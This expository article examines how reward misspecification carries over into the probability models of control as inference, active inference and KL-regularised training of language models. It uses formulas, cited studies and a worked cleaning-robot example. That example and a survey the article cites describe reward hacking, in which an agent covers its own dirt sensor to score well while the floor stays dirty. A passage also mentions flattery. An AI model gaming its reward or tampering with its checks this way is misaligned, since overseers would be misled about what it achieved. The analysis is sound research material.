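# Reward Misspecification as Model Misspecification in Inference-Based Control

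## What inference-based control asks a designer to specify

Inference-based control is a family of methods in artificial intelligence, robotics and theoretical neuroscience that treat choosing an action as statistical inference. An inference-based controller starts with a probability distribution over possible behaviour and calculates which behaviour is probable given that the behaviour succeeds. A conventional learning system instead searches for the behaviour that scores highest on a numerical goal. Much of the inference-based approach grew out of control theory in the 2000s, and the same mathematics now describes a common way of fine-tuning large language models.

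It is hard to tell a machine exactly what one wants. Some researchers hope that the probabilistic form will make this easier. A more sceptical view is that designers will now make the same mistakes in specifying a probability model that they used to make in specifying a goal. Comparing these views requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and following it produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A reward is a number assigned to each state and action, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

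The reward stands in for what the designers want, and reward misspecification is any difference between the two. The problem hardly arises in chess, where a designer can assign 1 to every won position, −1 to every lost one and 0 to all the rest, as Van Roy (2025) points out in the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*. Richer settings have too many states to score one by one, and Van Roy expects that a reward function for them will probably be wrong somewhere, whether people write it by hand or infer it from data.

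OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a mild case of reward misspecification. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread during training, when mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

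The training procedure had worked as intended here, but the reward was wrong. The mistake came to light because people disliked the answers. More facts about the world would not have exposed it, since no fact about the world contradicts a reward for goblins. An error about the world is a wrong claim about how observations or consequences arise, so observations can in principle expose it. Observations of the world alone cannot expose an error about what is wanted, because that error is a wrong encoding of the goal.

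A small error in the reward can cause a large loss. Van Roy gives an example with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth some large number M. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and afterwards it returns to the common state for a long time. Suppose the designer assigns the stepping stone a reward of M/20 to encourage progress. If the waits in the common state are long enough, the policy with the highest average reward under the designer's specification is to stay on the stepping stone forever. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible in that environment.

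### The vocabulary of inference

Bayesian inference updates beliefs using evidence. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results sum to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. The procedure returns a posterior even when no hypothesis in the model matches the process that generates the data, which statisticians call model misspecification.

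One more quantity recurs throughout. The Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats or bits, depending on the base of the logarithm. The order of the distributions matters, because if q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p, KL(q‖p) is infinite, while KL(p‖q) can still be small.

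In inference-based control, the hypotheses are possible behaviours and the evidence is success. Unlike the evidence in ordinary statistics, success has not happened yet when the controller conditions on it, and the designer has to specify what would count as success.

### Control as inference

The standard account of the first form is Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Levine starts from an ordinary model of states and actions, which contains no notion of better or worse, and adds an artificial yes-or-no variable at every time step. This optimality variable means "this step succeeded", and its probability depends on the reward:

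p(success | state, action) = exp(reward / temperature)

The temperature sets how strongly reward counts, and a lower temperature means stronger optimisation. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the reward must not exceed 0. If the reward has an upper limit, the designer can ensure this by subtracting that limit from every reward. At a temperature of 1, a reward of 0 means certain success and a reward of −1 means success with probability 0.37.

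Now suppose that every step succeeded, and apply Bayes' rule. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the result is

p(trajectory | success) ∝ p(trajectory under the dynamics) × exp(total reward / temperature)

The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, given an action. When they involve no chance, the best trajectory is the most probable, and worse trajectories are exponentially less probable. Levine shows that in this case the calculation maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. As the temperature falls towards zero, this approaches ordinary reward maximisation.

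Levine concedes that the exponential may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it on the grounds that it produces a natural posterior. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) repeats the phrase as a criticism and attributes the formula's wide acceptance to mathematical convenience.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes control as inference with an example in which an agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. One action gives a reward of 1, another either always gives +2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The uncertain action has a 50% chance of being the best, and the agent could find out by trying it once. But its expected reward is 0, so the exponential formula ranks it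 below all the others. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it gets a probability of about 0.4%. The "posterior" in control as inference therefore converts a stated reward into behaviour rather than expressing a belief about which action is best, and it can be no better than that reward.

### Active inference

Karl Friston and others developed active inference in theoretical neuroscience to explain how living things perceive and act, and engineers now use it for artificial agents too. The agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over everything it might encounter. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) uses a model with a starting state, dynamics, an observation model that predicts what the agent will see in each state, and a prior over plans. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, unlike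 a policy, which can react to what happens.

In this model, the designer specifies a preference distribution instead of a reward, which gives high probability to the outcomes the agent is meant to bring about. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. The agent then favours plans with low expected free energy, a score that falls as the expected outcomes get closer to the preferred ones and as expected information gain rises.

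Nuijten and colleagues write that the preference distribution can be read as proportional to an exponentiated reward. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) shows this resemblance in an engineering application. The designers wanted one mechanical structure to deform and another to vibrate less. They gave each possible observation a relative log-probability, then exponentiated and rescaled these numbers to get probabilities. As with rewards, the relative sizes of the numbers determine how much each preference counts in the choice of action.

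Control as inference and active inference encode the goal in different places. According to *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020), control as inference puts value into a likelihood attached to a separate variable and leaves the model of the world unchanged, while active inference puts value into a prior over observations, which biases the model towards predicting what the agent prefers. A designer who inspects an active inference model therefore has to separate the numbers that represent predictions from those that represent preferences.

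### KL-regularised reinforcement learning

The third form is the most widely used, though many of the people who use it would not call it inference. It starts from a base policy, a default distribution over behaviour. For a language model this is usually the model as it stood before reward training. The training then rewards good answers and charges a price for moving away from the base policy:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

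Here y is an answer to a given prompt, π the policy in training, π₀ the base policy, r the reward and β the temperature. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the KL term as protection against a faulty reward, because a policy trained only to maximise the score of a reward model learned from human judgements may exploit that model's errors. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives another reason, which holds even for a perfect reward. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie, and a language model that can write only one text is of little use.

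The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Write out the KL divergence and move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to 1. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution q:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

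Substituting Z q(y) into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals q. So q is the unique best policy.

This is Bayes' rule with the base policy as prior, exp(r/β) as likelihood and q as posterior, and Korbak and colleagues read it that way. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to earlier work in control theory, by Todorov in 2007 and independently by Kappen in 2005, and observes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the exponential a "pseudo-likelihood", which seems more careful because no random process produced any data. Fan also notes that the same objective covers rewards from human preferences and from automatic correctness checks, and that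 many practical training algorithms only approximate it.

Suppose the base policy gives a plain answer probability 0.9 and a detailed answer probability 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 2. The detailed answer's probability rises to 0.45 at a temperature of 1, to 0.86 at 0.5, and to only 0.14 at 5. Doubling both rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the scale of the reward and the temperature are one decision. An answer that the base policy gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

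### The designer's entries

All three forms require several components instead of a reward alone, and the designer has to specify each one by hand or choose what to learn it from.

| What must be supplied | Control as inference | Active inference | KL-regularised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Needed for planning; some algorithms learn from samples of the real environment instead | Needed; the agent often learns it | Not needed for single text answers |
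| Observation model | Needed only if the agent cannot see the full state | Needed; known in advance or learned | Not needed for single text answers |
| Base policy | Usually uniform over actions | A prior over plans or policies | Needed; usually the model before reward training |
| Success likelihood or preference distribution | exp(reward/temperature) for each state and action | A distribution over preferred states or observations | exp(reward/temperature) for each answer, often from a learned reward model |
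| Temperature | Explicit, or absorbed into the scale of the reward | No separate number; the sharpness of the preferences plays a similar part | Explicit |

The dynamics and observation models are claims about the world, and experience can correct them. The success likelihood, the preference distribution and the temperature specify what the designer wants and how strongly. The base policy is harder to classify because it may describe how people behave, how the designer would like the agent to behave by default, or some of each. Levine remarks that a non-uniform prior over actions can always go into the reward instead, so the division between base policy and reward is partly a matter of convention.

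The claim examined here is that the specification problem still exists but has moved into these entries. Some of the clearest support comes from researchers who use these methods. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and that the active inference literature has paid hardly any attention to how to do it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish failing to approximate the target distribution from misspecifying the model, by which they mean not capturing the task preferences, so reward misspecification is already a kind of model misspecification in their terms. They add that a reward model is always a proxy.

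The opposing claim is that the probabilistic form makes the designer's job easier. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) make the boldest version of this claim in *Active inference*. They agree that reward functions are hard to craft and say that active inference "bypasses this problem", because prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace the reward. On its own this argument is weak, since they also allow that a reward function can be read as a log prior preference, or the reverse. Their better argument is that an agent can learn its preferences from experience. But their agent learns to prefer the kinds of outcome it finds it can achieve, and they acknowledge that from the standpoint of reinforcement learning this may look like minimising reward. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) proposes learning the preferences from skilled demonstrators instead. That at least ties them to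 something a person did, though the designer must still choose the experts and assume that their behaviour shows what is wanted.

Levine's version is more modest and harder to dismiss. Reward designers often combine the real objective and tricks that help the algorithm into a single number. A probabilistic reading gives that number a definite meaning, and Levine suggests that future work might use this to make reward design more systematic. Specifying the dynamics and the goal separately could also make mistakes easier to find, if a designer can test the dynamics against data without changing the goal. This would help with errors about the world, but for errors about the goal, the designer would still need information about what people want, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

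## How a wrong reward becomes a wrong probability model

In control as inference and in KL-regularised reinforcement learning, a mistake in the reward has the same effect on behaviour as a mistake in the probability model. The proof is short and also shows how large the effect is.

### The translation

Let u(y) be the intended reward for a behaviour y, meaning the number that would express exactly what the designers want. Let r(y) be the reward they actually code. The error is the difference:

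e(y) = r(y) − u(y)

As before, π₀ is the base policy and β the temperature. The best policy under the coded reward, πᵣ, is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Writing r as u + e splits the exponential in two:

πᵣ(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/β) × exp(e(y)/β)

Without the last factor, this would be πᵤ, the policy that the intended reward produces. The coded reward therefore produces the intended policy multiplied by exp(e/β) and rescaled to sum to 1:

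πᵣ(y) = πᵤ(y) exp(e(y)/β) / Σ πᵤ(z) exp(e(z)/β)

Factors can be multiplied in any order, so the error factor can be grouped with either of the other two without changing the behaviour. Grouping it with exp(u/β) gives a wrong success likelihood and a correct base policy, while grouping it with π₀ and rescaling gives a wrong base policy and a correct reward.

The formula requires that the policies give positive probability to the same behaviours and that the rescaling sum is finite. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states both conditions in its own derivation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the underlying equivalence for whole sequences of states, so y can be a trajectory as well as a single answer. The formula changes slightly for active inference. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) assumes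 that the preference distribution is proportional to an exponentiated reward. Under that assumption, a reward error multiplies the probability of each plan by the exponential of the average error over the outcomes the agent predicts from that plan.

A reward error that is the same for every behaviour cancels in the rescaling. Any other error has an exponential effect, because the formula converts differences in reward into ratios of probability. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) proves that this conversion is the only one that meets three requirements: more useful events get more probability, only differences in utility matter, and gains in utility add up. This partly answers the objection that the exponential is arbitrary, though a designer need not accept the three requirements.

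*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a special case for language models trained on human preferences. The coded reward is a weighted average, αq + (1 − α)s, of an answer's true acceptability q and some spurious quality s. The error is (1 − α)(s − q), so training favours answers whose spurious quality exceeds their acceptability. The paper also gives a small example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive.

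### An example with three behaviours

Suppose a cleaning robot can clean the floor thoroughly (A), clean it quickly (B) or cover its own dirt sensor (C). The designers want a clean floor, but the reward they code depends on how little dirt the sensor detects. This reward is correct for A and B, but it gives the loophole, C, a score of 6 instead of −5.

| | A: thorough | B: quick | C: covers sensor |
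|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Intended reward | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Coded reward | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Intended policy, temperature 1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.00002 |
| Coded policy, temperature 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Coded policy, temperature 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

The error is 0 for A and B and 11 for C. At a temperature of 1, this error multiplies the odds of C by exp(11), about 60,000. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares that factor to about 3.6 billion. The average coded reward rises from 1.25 under the base policy to 3.83 at a temperature of 1 and 5.96 at 0.5, while the average intended reward falls from 1.14 to −1.97 and then −4.93. This fits the definition of reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), in which optimisation moves probability towards outputs that maximise the coded reward and degrade the true objective.

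The same survey counts a reward as misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. This definition is too narrow for inference-based control. If the designers had scored C correctly and given A a reward of 3 instead of 2, the ranking would be right, but the robot would choose A with probability 0.65 instead of 0.41.

The same choice probabilities can result from a correct reward and a wrong base policy. Multiplying C's base probability by exp(11) and rescaling gives 0.0003 for A, 0.0013 for B and 0.998 for C. Combining this base policy with the intended rewards at a temperature of 1 again produces 0.19, 0.28 and 0.53. Someone who saw only the robot's choices could not tell whether its designers had set the reward for covering the sensor too high or had started from a base policy that almost always covers it.

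### Why behaviour does not reveal the faulty factor

The policy depends on the reward and the base policy only through the sum

r(y) + β log π₀(y)

Adding any function f(y) to the reward and subtracting f(y)/β from the logarithm of the base policy leaves the behaviour unchanged. Once the base policy is normalized again, the sum of its logarithm and the reward divided by β changes by at most a constant. Levine remarks that any non-uniform action prior can go into the reward, which is one direction of moving terms between the two.

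*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) writes a trajectory's probability as a product of the starting-state probability, the dynamics, the prior policy and the exponentiated total reward. If the prior policy chooses one step at a time, moving part of the reward into it requires rescaling its probabilities to sum to 1 in every state. The normalizer can vary between states, so its logarithm must be added back to the reward. A term that depends on the whole trajectory can also be moved if the prior is defined over whole trajectories, but when the dynamics are stochastic, the new prior may be a distribution that no policy can produce.

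Decision theorists have long known a more general version of this problem. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The complete-class theorem guarantees that every admissible rule is optimal for some pairing of a probability model with a loss function, where loss is negative reward. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, stress that this pair is "never unique". To infer people's beliefs and goals from their choices in experiments, they added prior assumptions about both.

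Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, use the same freedom to eliminate cost functions from active inference. They show that prior beliefs about how states will change can reproduce any optimal policy. In one simulation, a car has to park on a slope too steep for its engine, so it first backs up the opposite slope to gain speed. The model has no reward for parking, only a prior belief that the car will end up at the parking place with zero velocity. But someone still had to specify the parking place in that prior, and if they had specified the wrong location, the car would have gone there instead.

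Friston and colleagues also argue that priors can express more than value functions can. They say a value function over states gives each state a single value, so it cannot specify the circular part of a movement such as walking or handwriting. If they are right, some priors have no equivalent reward defined over states alone. This limit disappears if the reward can depend on whole trajectories, because the reward can then be the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's desired probability to its base probability. Such rewards also give designers more ways to specify the wrong movement.

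Knowing the base policy removes most of the ambiguity. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(y) = β log( πᵣ(y) / π₀(y) ) + constant

Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains language models on human comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this formula. The constant can differ between prompts, and *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) makes the corresponding point that a posterior update does not determine individual rewards without a convention for the baseline.

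Changing the temperature can also separate the two explanations. At 0.5, the robot with the wrong reward covers its sensor 99% of the time. The robot with the wrong base policy and the correct reward does so only 0.16% of the time, because the penalty for C now counts double. An engineer who can run the controller at two known temperatures, with everything else fixed, can solve for the base policy and all differences in reward. This recovers the numbers the designers put in, but the engineer must still ask the designers what they intended to find out which number is a mistake.

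### Equal behaviour, unequal design problems

The two faulty robots behave alike, but a designer would be more likely to notice the wrong base policy than the wrong reward. Almost any sample from the wrong base policy would show the robot covering its sensor. The robot with the wrong reward has the correct base policy, which produces C only once in a hundred samples. A designer who looked at 20 of them would have an 82% chance of never seeing C, and one who did see it would still have to check its score to find the error.

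The translation is therefore weak evidence about which form is easier to specify. People may find it easier to collect examples of acceptable behaviour than to choose numbers, and in that case a base policy is a good way to encode what they know. But an equally small slip can make a probability model wrong. Korbak and colleagues describe a language model that must never swear. They multiply the base policy by a factor of 0 or 1, which removes some texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. As printed, their formula sets the factor to 1 for texts that contain a curse and 0 for all others, so a model that followed it would produce only texts that contain curses. A reader can correct the formula because the next sentence makes the intention clear, but an algorithm that received only the formula could not.

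### No data stand behind the success likelihood

Model misspecification usually means a mismatch between a model and the process that generates the data, so calling a wrong reward a wrong likelihood stretches the term. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), which analyses how wrong models can make flattery look like a rational policy for an AI system, uses the usual sense, in which a correctly specified agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions match an objective data-generating process.

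The likelihood of the optimality variable, exp(r/β), is chosen by definition rather than fitted to records of whether each step "succeeded". *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the definition as a mathematical trick that makes the log-likelihood equal the reward, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the likelihood "really just a non-negative weighting term". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions a version without the variable, which gives each state and action a positive weight instead of a probability of success.

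Statisticians often compare models by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data after averaging over its prior. In the robot example, the corresponding quantity is the average probability of success under the base policy, but comparing the two rewards this way is meaningless because there was no observation. The result depends on an arbitrary constant. Rewards must be at most 0 for this calculation, so a constant has to be subtracted first, as *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) does for the same reason. Subtracting each reward function's own maximum gives success an average probability of 0.49 under the intended reward and 0.02 under the coded one, so the intended reward looks like the better model. Subtracting 10 from both gives 0.00016 and 0.00035, so the coded reward looks better, even though neither subtraction changes any policy.

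Tarbouriech and colleagues give the variable a concrete meaning by having it mark the actions that the optimal policy would take in an environment the agent does not fully know. The probability of that event can therefore be right or wrong, and they show that the exponential formula's estimate of it can be arbitrarily wrong. But "optimal" still means optimal for the reward as coded, so their better inference would make the robot more certain that covering the sensor was the best action.

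So a success likelihood can be wrong only relative to somebody's intentions, and those intentions may not be settled. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from three earlier projects that trained language models on human judgements. In the first, agreement was 68% between pairs of annotators and 77% between annotators and researchers. Agreement between pairs of annotators was 72% in the second, and agreement between annotators and researchers was 63% in the third. With that much disagreement, the intended reward u is an idealisation, and the error e depends on whose u one chooses.

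### Errors about the world and errors about what is wanted

Philosophers distinguish believing from wanting by direction of fit. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* explains that belief-like states work well when they adjust to fit the world, while desire-like states work well when the world comes to match them. A mismatch with the world makes a belief mistaken but leaves a desire merely unsatisfied.

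Probability theory gives this difference a precise form. Suppose an agent is uncertain both about the dynamics and about what its designers want, and treats the two as independent. It then collects observations D of how its environment behaves. These observations depend on the dynamics and not on anyone's wishes, so p(D | dynamics, intent) is the same for every possible intent. Bayes' rule can change the agent's beliefs about the dynamics, but

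p(intent | D) = p(intent)

If the robot expects its brush to work as well on carpet as on wood, a few attempts on carpet will correct that. But it could cover its sensor a thousand times and learn, with complete accuracy, that the reading drops to zero and the floor stays dirty. The reward for C would still be 6, because no prediction has failed.

Some errors seem to combine a wrong goal with a false belief about the world. For example, the designers may have rewarded low readings because they wrongly believed that the sensor would detect little dirt only when the floor was clean. Watching the robot would expose this mistake to them, because they know that they wanted a clean floor. But an observation can reveal a goal error only to someone who has independent information about the goal, and the robot's model contains none.

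That information can come from observing people, whose choices do depend on what they want, but also on how well they plan. Someone who always takes B may prefer B, or may prefer A and choose badly. This problem is central to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot be uniquely decomposed into a reward and a planning method. Watching the person in more environments does not solve this, and neither does a preference for simple explanations. They conclude that inferring what someone wants also requires normative assumptions, which observations alone cannot supply.

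Not everyone in active inference accepts a sharp line between belief and desire. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, considers the dichotomy unnecessary and treats desire as a kind of hierarchical inference. That may be a good account of how a brain produces desires, but we still need to know whether a given number should change when it doesn't match reality. A review of Parr and colleagues' textbook on active inference points out that they acknowledge a similar duality: a model can fit the world because it accounts for what the agent senses, or because the agent has made its preferred sensations come true. If a heating controller "predicts" 20 degrees and measures 15, the number 20 alone doesn't determine whether to revise the prediction or turn up the heating.

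### The case for the probabilistic form

Supporters of inference-based control can accept all this and still argue that the approach makes faults easier to find. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) make this case best in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?*. They argue that when an active inference agent behaves oddly, the fault lies in its beliefs, its preferences or its model assumptions, since the decision rule always minimises expected free energy. An observer can then inspect each component and reconstruct why the agent chose a particular action. Korbak and colleagues' distinction between a misspecified target and a failed approximation also helps to locate faults. If the robot covers its sensor 53% of the time and the exact posterior is also 53%, the algorithm has matched its target and the designers should look for the fault in what they specified.

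This is a real benefit, but much of it does not require inference. A conventional reinforcement learning system that plans with a world model also keeps its dynamics apart from its reward, so its designers can check each separately. Not every inference-based controller keeps them apart. Millidge and colleagues point out that active inference builds preferences into the world model. Inspection is also far easier in the maze that Wilson and colleagues use, which has three actions and four possible observations, than in a language model whose base policy and reward model are both large neural networks.

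Unlike pure reward maximisation, an explicit base policy gives a degree of protection that designers can calculate. To keep the robot from covering its sensor more than 1% of the time despite the wrong reward, they would need to lower C's base probability to about one in 11,000 at a temperature of 1, or about one in a million at 0.5. But they can calculate this only if they know which behaviours the reward might overrate, and by how much.

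## Writing goals as a distribution over preferred outcomes

An active inference agent scores every plan by its expected free energy. Researchers split this score into terms in two ways that give the same total, and each split shows something that is hard to see in the other.

### Expected free energy, term by term

Let C(o) be the probability that the preference distribution gives to an observation o. Let q(o) and q(s) be the agent's own predictions of the observations and hidden states that would follow from a plan. The most common form, which Wei takes as a starting point, is

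expected free energy = −E[ log C(o) ] − E[ KL( q(s|o) ‖ q(s) ) ]

Here E is an average over the observations the agent predicts, and q(s|o) is what the agent would believe about the state after seeing o. The average of log C(o) is the plan's pragmatic value, which is high if the plan will probably lead to preferred observations. The average KL divergence is the plan's epistemic value, or expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects new observations to move its beliefs. Both terms are subtracted, so a lower score is better.

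The other form is

expected free energy = KL( q(o) ‖ C(o) ) + E[ H(o|s) ]

Risk is the KL divergence between predicted and preferred observations. Ambiguity is the average of H(o|s), which measures how unpredictable the observation would be even if the agent knew the state.

The two forms are equal because expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the first formula combines the entropy with the average of log C(o) to give the risk, and leaves the ambiguity as a separate term. For longer plans, the agent adds up the scores of the individual steps. If it is still learning how its environment works, it also gives credit to plans from which it expects to learn about the dynamics.

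To see how the terms behave, suppose the cleaning robot from the earlier example has a dirt sensor that reads either low or high, and its designers give a low reading a preferred probability of 0.9. Cleaning leaves the floor clean with probability 0.8, and the sensor then reports the floor's condition correctly 90% of the time. Covering the sensor guarantees a low reading.

| In nats | Clean the floor | Cover the sensor |
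|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic value | −0.677 | −0.105 |
| Epistemic value | 0.248 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.429 | 0.105 |

The robot covers its sensor. In pragmatic and epistemic terms, it does so because covering the sensor guarantees a low reading, and the information it would gain by looking at the floor is not enough to outweigh this. In terms of risk and ambiguity, the risks are almost equal, so the choice depends on ambiguity. The ambiguity term penalises noisy observations, which usually steers an agent towards places where it can see well. But a covered sensor always gives the same reading, so it has no ambiguity, even though it reveals nothing about the floor.

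### Turning a reward into a preference distribution

A designer who already has a reward function R can convert it into preferences with the same exponential as in control as inference:

C(o) = exp(λR(o)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. λ is the inverse temperature, so a higher λ means stronger preferences. If the robot's reward is 0 for a low reading and −1 for a high one, a λ of 2.2 gives the preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A λ of 0.5 gives 0.62 and 0.38, and a λ of 5 gives 0.993 and 0.007.

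Taking logarithms shows what λ does to behaviour. Since log C(o) equals λR(o) minus a constant, minimising expected free energy means maximising

expected reward + (1/λ) × expected information gain

Wei derives this expression and treats λ as a setting the designer has to balance. One unit of reward is worth λ nats of information. A reward function doesn't specify this exchange rate, so a designer who converts one into preferences has to choose it.

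When λ is very large, the information term has little effect. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) study this limit, in which the preference distribution puts all its probability on the outcomes with the highest reward. They prove that the plan with the lowest expected free energy then also has the highest expected reward, if the agent knows the dynamics and infers the current state exactly. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes one that keeps its future states varied and its observations informative.

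Even in this limit, the standard version of active inference guarantees the best action only when the agent plans a single step ahead. Suppose an action leads at random to one of two locked doors, and the agent must then pick the key that fits. An agent that sees the door before choosing a key always succeeds, but one that follows a fixed plan must choose the key in advance and succeeds half the time. An agent that compares fixed plans would therefore reject this action in favor of an alternative with a 70% chance of success. Da Costa and colleagues show that a more recent version, sophisticated inference, removes this limitation by finding the best response to each possible next state.

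### The case for preferences

Da Costa and colleagues also explain why someone might want preferences instead of rewards. Reinforcement learning starts from the principle that an agent should maximise reward, whereas active inference starts from a description of systems that keep their structure over time, as living things do. On this view, a goal is a prior in the agent's own model about the outcomes that an agent of its kind brings about, so the environment does not have to send a reward signal.

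They also argue that writing the goal this way leads the agent to explore. Reinforcement learning systems usually explore because they act partly at random or because a designer has added a novelty bonus to the reward. In active inference, directed exploration "emerges naturally" from the expected free energy. An agent gathers information until it has resolved enough uncertainty, and after that its preferences dominate its choice of plan. The expected free energy has explicit terms for reward and information, so an engineer can calculate how much each contributes to a plan's score.

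The information term in active inference does drive exploration, but Millidge and colleagues show that it appears because the framework puts value into a prior. Control as inference puts value into the likelihood instead, which produces no such term, so its agents explore only by varying their actions at random. The derivation does not adjust the amount of exploration to what the task needs.

A reward maximiser can also have good reason to explore. Wei compares active inference with the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward, taking into account what the agent may learn later. Under this policy, information is worth the extra reward it makes possible. In the example with the keys, seeing which door it faces raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to 100%, so if opening the door gives a reward of 1, the observation is worth 0.5. Suppose the wall is also equally likely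 to be blue or green. Seeing its colour provides as much information, one bit, but adds no reward. Expected free energy credits both bits equally if the agent's model includes the wall's colour as a hidden state, so the designer's choice of which hidden states to model also determines what the agent will be curious about.

Wei's main result is more favourable to active inference. The standard version plans as if no further observations will arrive, so it undervalues gathering information, and the information term partly makes up for this. Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, and this limit is smaller than the one for a similar planner without the information term. This does not prove that the actual loss is smaller, and the assumptions are strong. One is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, but a sensor with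 two readings can provide at most 0.69. Another is that the designer has already set the preferences so that reward outweighs information in the right way. Sophisticated inference accounts for future observations when planning, so the information term is no longer needed to correct the agent's pursuit of reward and may only reduce the reward it earns.

Researchers also dispute whether goals belong to the agent's model. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, argue that they do not. Much of the literature uses P(o) for both the preference distribution and the probability the model assigns to an observation. The model's probabilities change as it learns, while the agent's preferences usually stay fixed, so the two cannot in general be the same distribution. Champion and colleagues therefore treat preferences as a separate target, and they note that recent presentations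 of active inference avoid the confusion. This weakens the claim that active inference has replaced the reward with something different in kind, because a fixed target outside the model plays much the same role as a reward function.

### How strong the preferences should be

Wei warns that an agent whose λ is too low may be "distracted" by information and neglect its task. Suppose the cleaning robot could inspect a cupboard instead of cleaning. A light inside is equally likely to be on or off, so looking would give the robot 0.69 nats of information. If the robot doesn't clean, the floor is clean with probability only 0.2, and the chance of a low dirt reading falls from 0.74 to 0.26. Inspecting the cupboard therefore yields 0.48 fewer units of reward than cleaning but 0.69 more nats of information, so the robot prefers to inspect the cupboard whenever λ is below 1.44.

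Wei advises making the differences in reward large enough, since a designer will rarely know the Bayes-optimal behaviour in advance. This works when the reward is correct, but this robot's reward depends on the sensor reading, and the robot prefers covering the sensor to cleaning whenever λ is above 0.95. It inspects the cupboard when λ is below 1.27 and covers the sensor when λ is above 1.27, so no value of λ makes it clean the floor.

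Once the robot had learned everything about the cupboard, the floor and the sensor, seeking information would no longer distract it, but it would then cover the sensor at any λ above zero.

### States or observations

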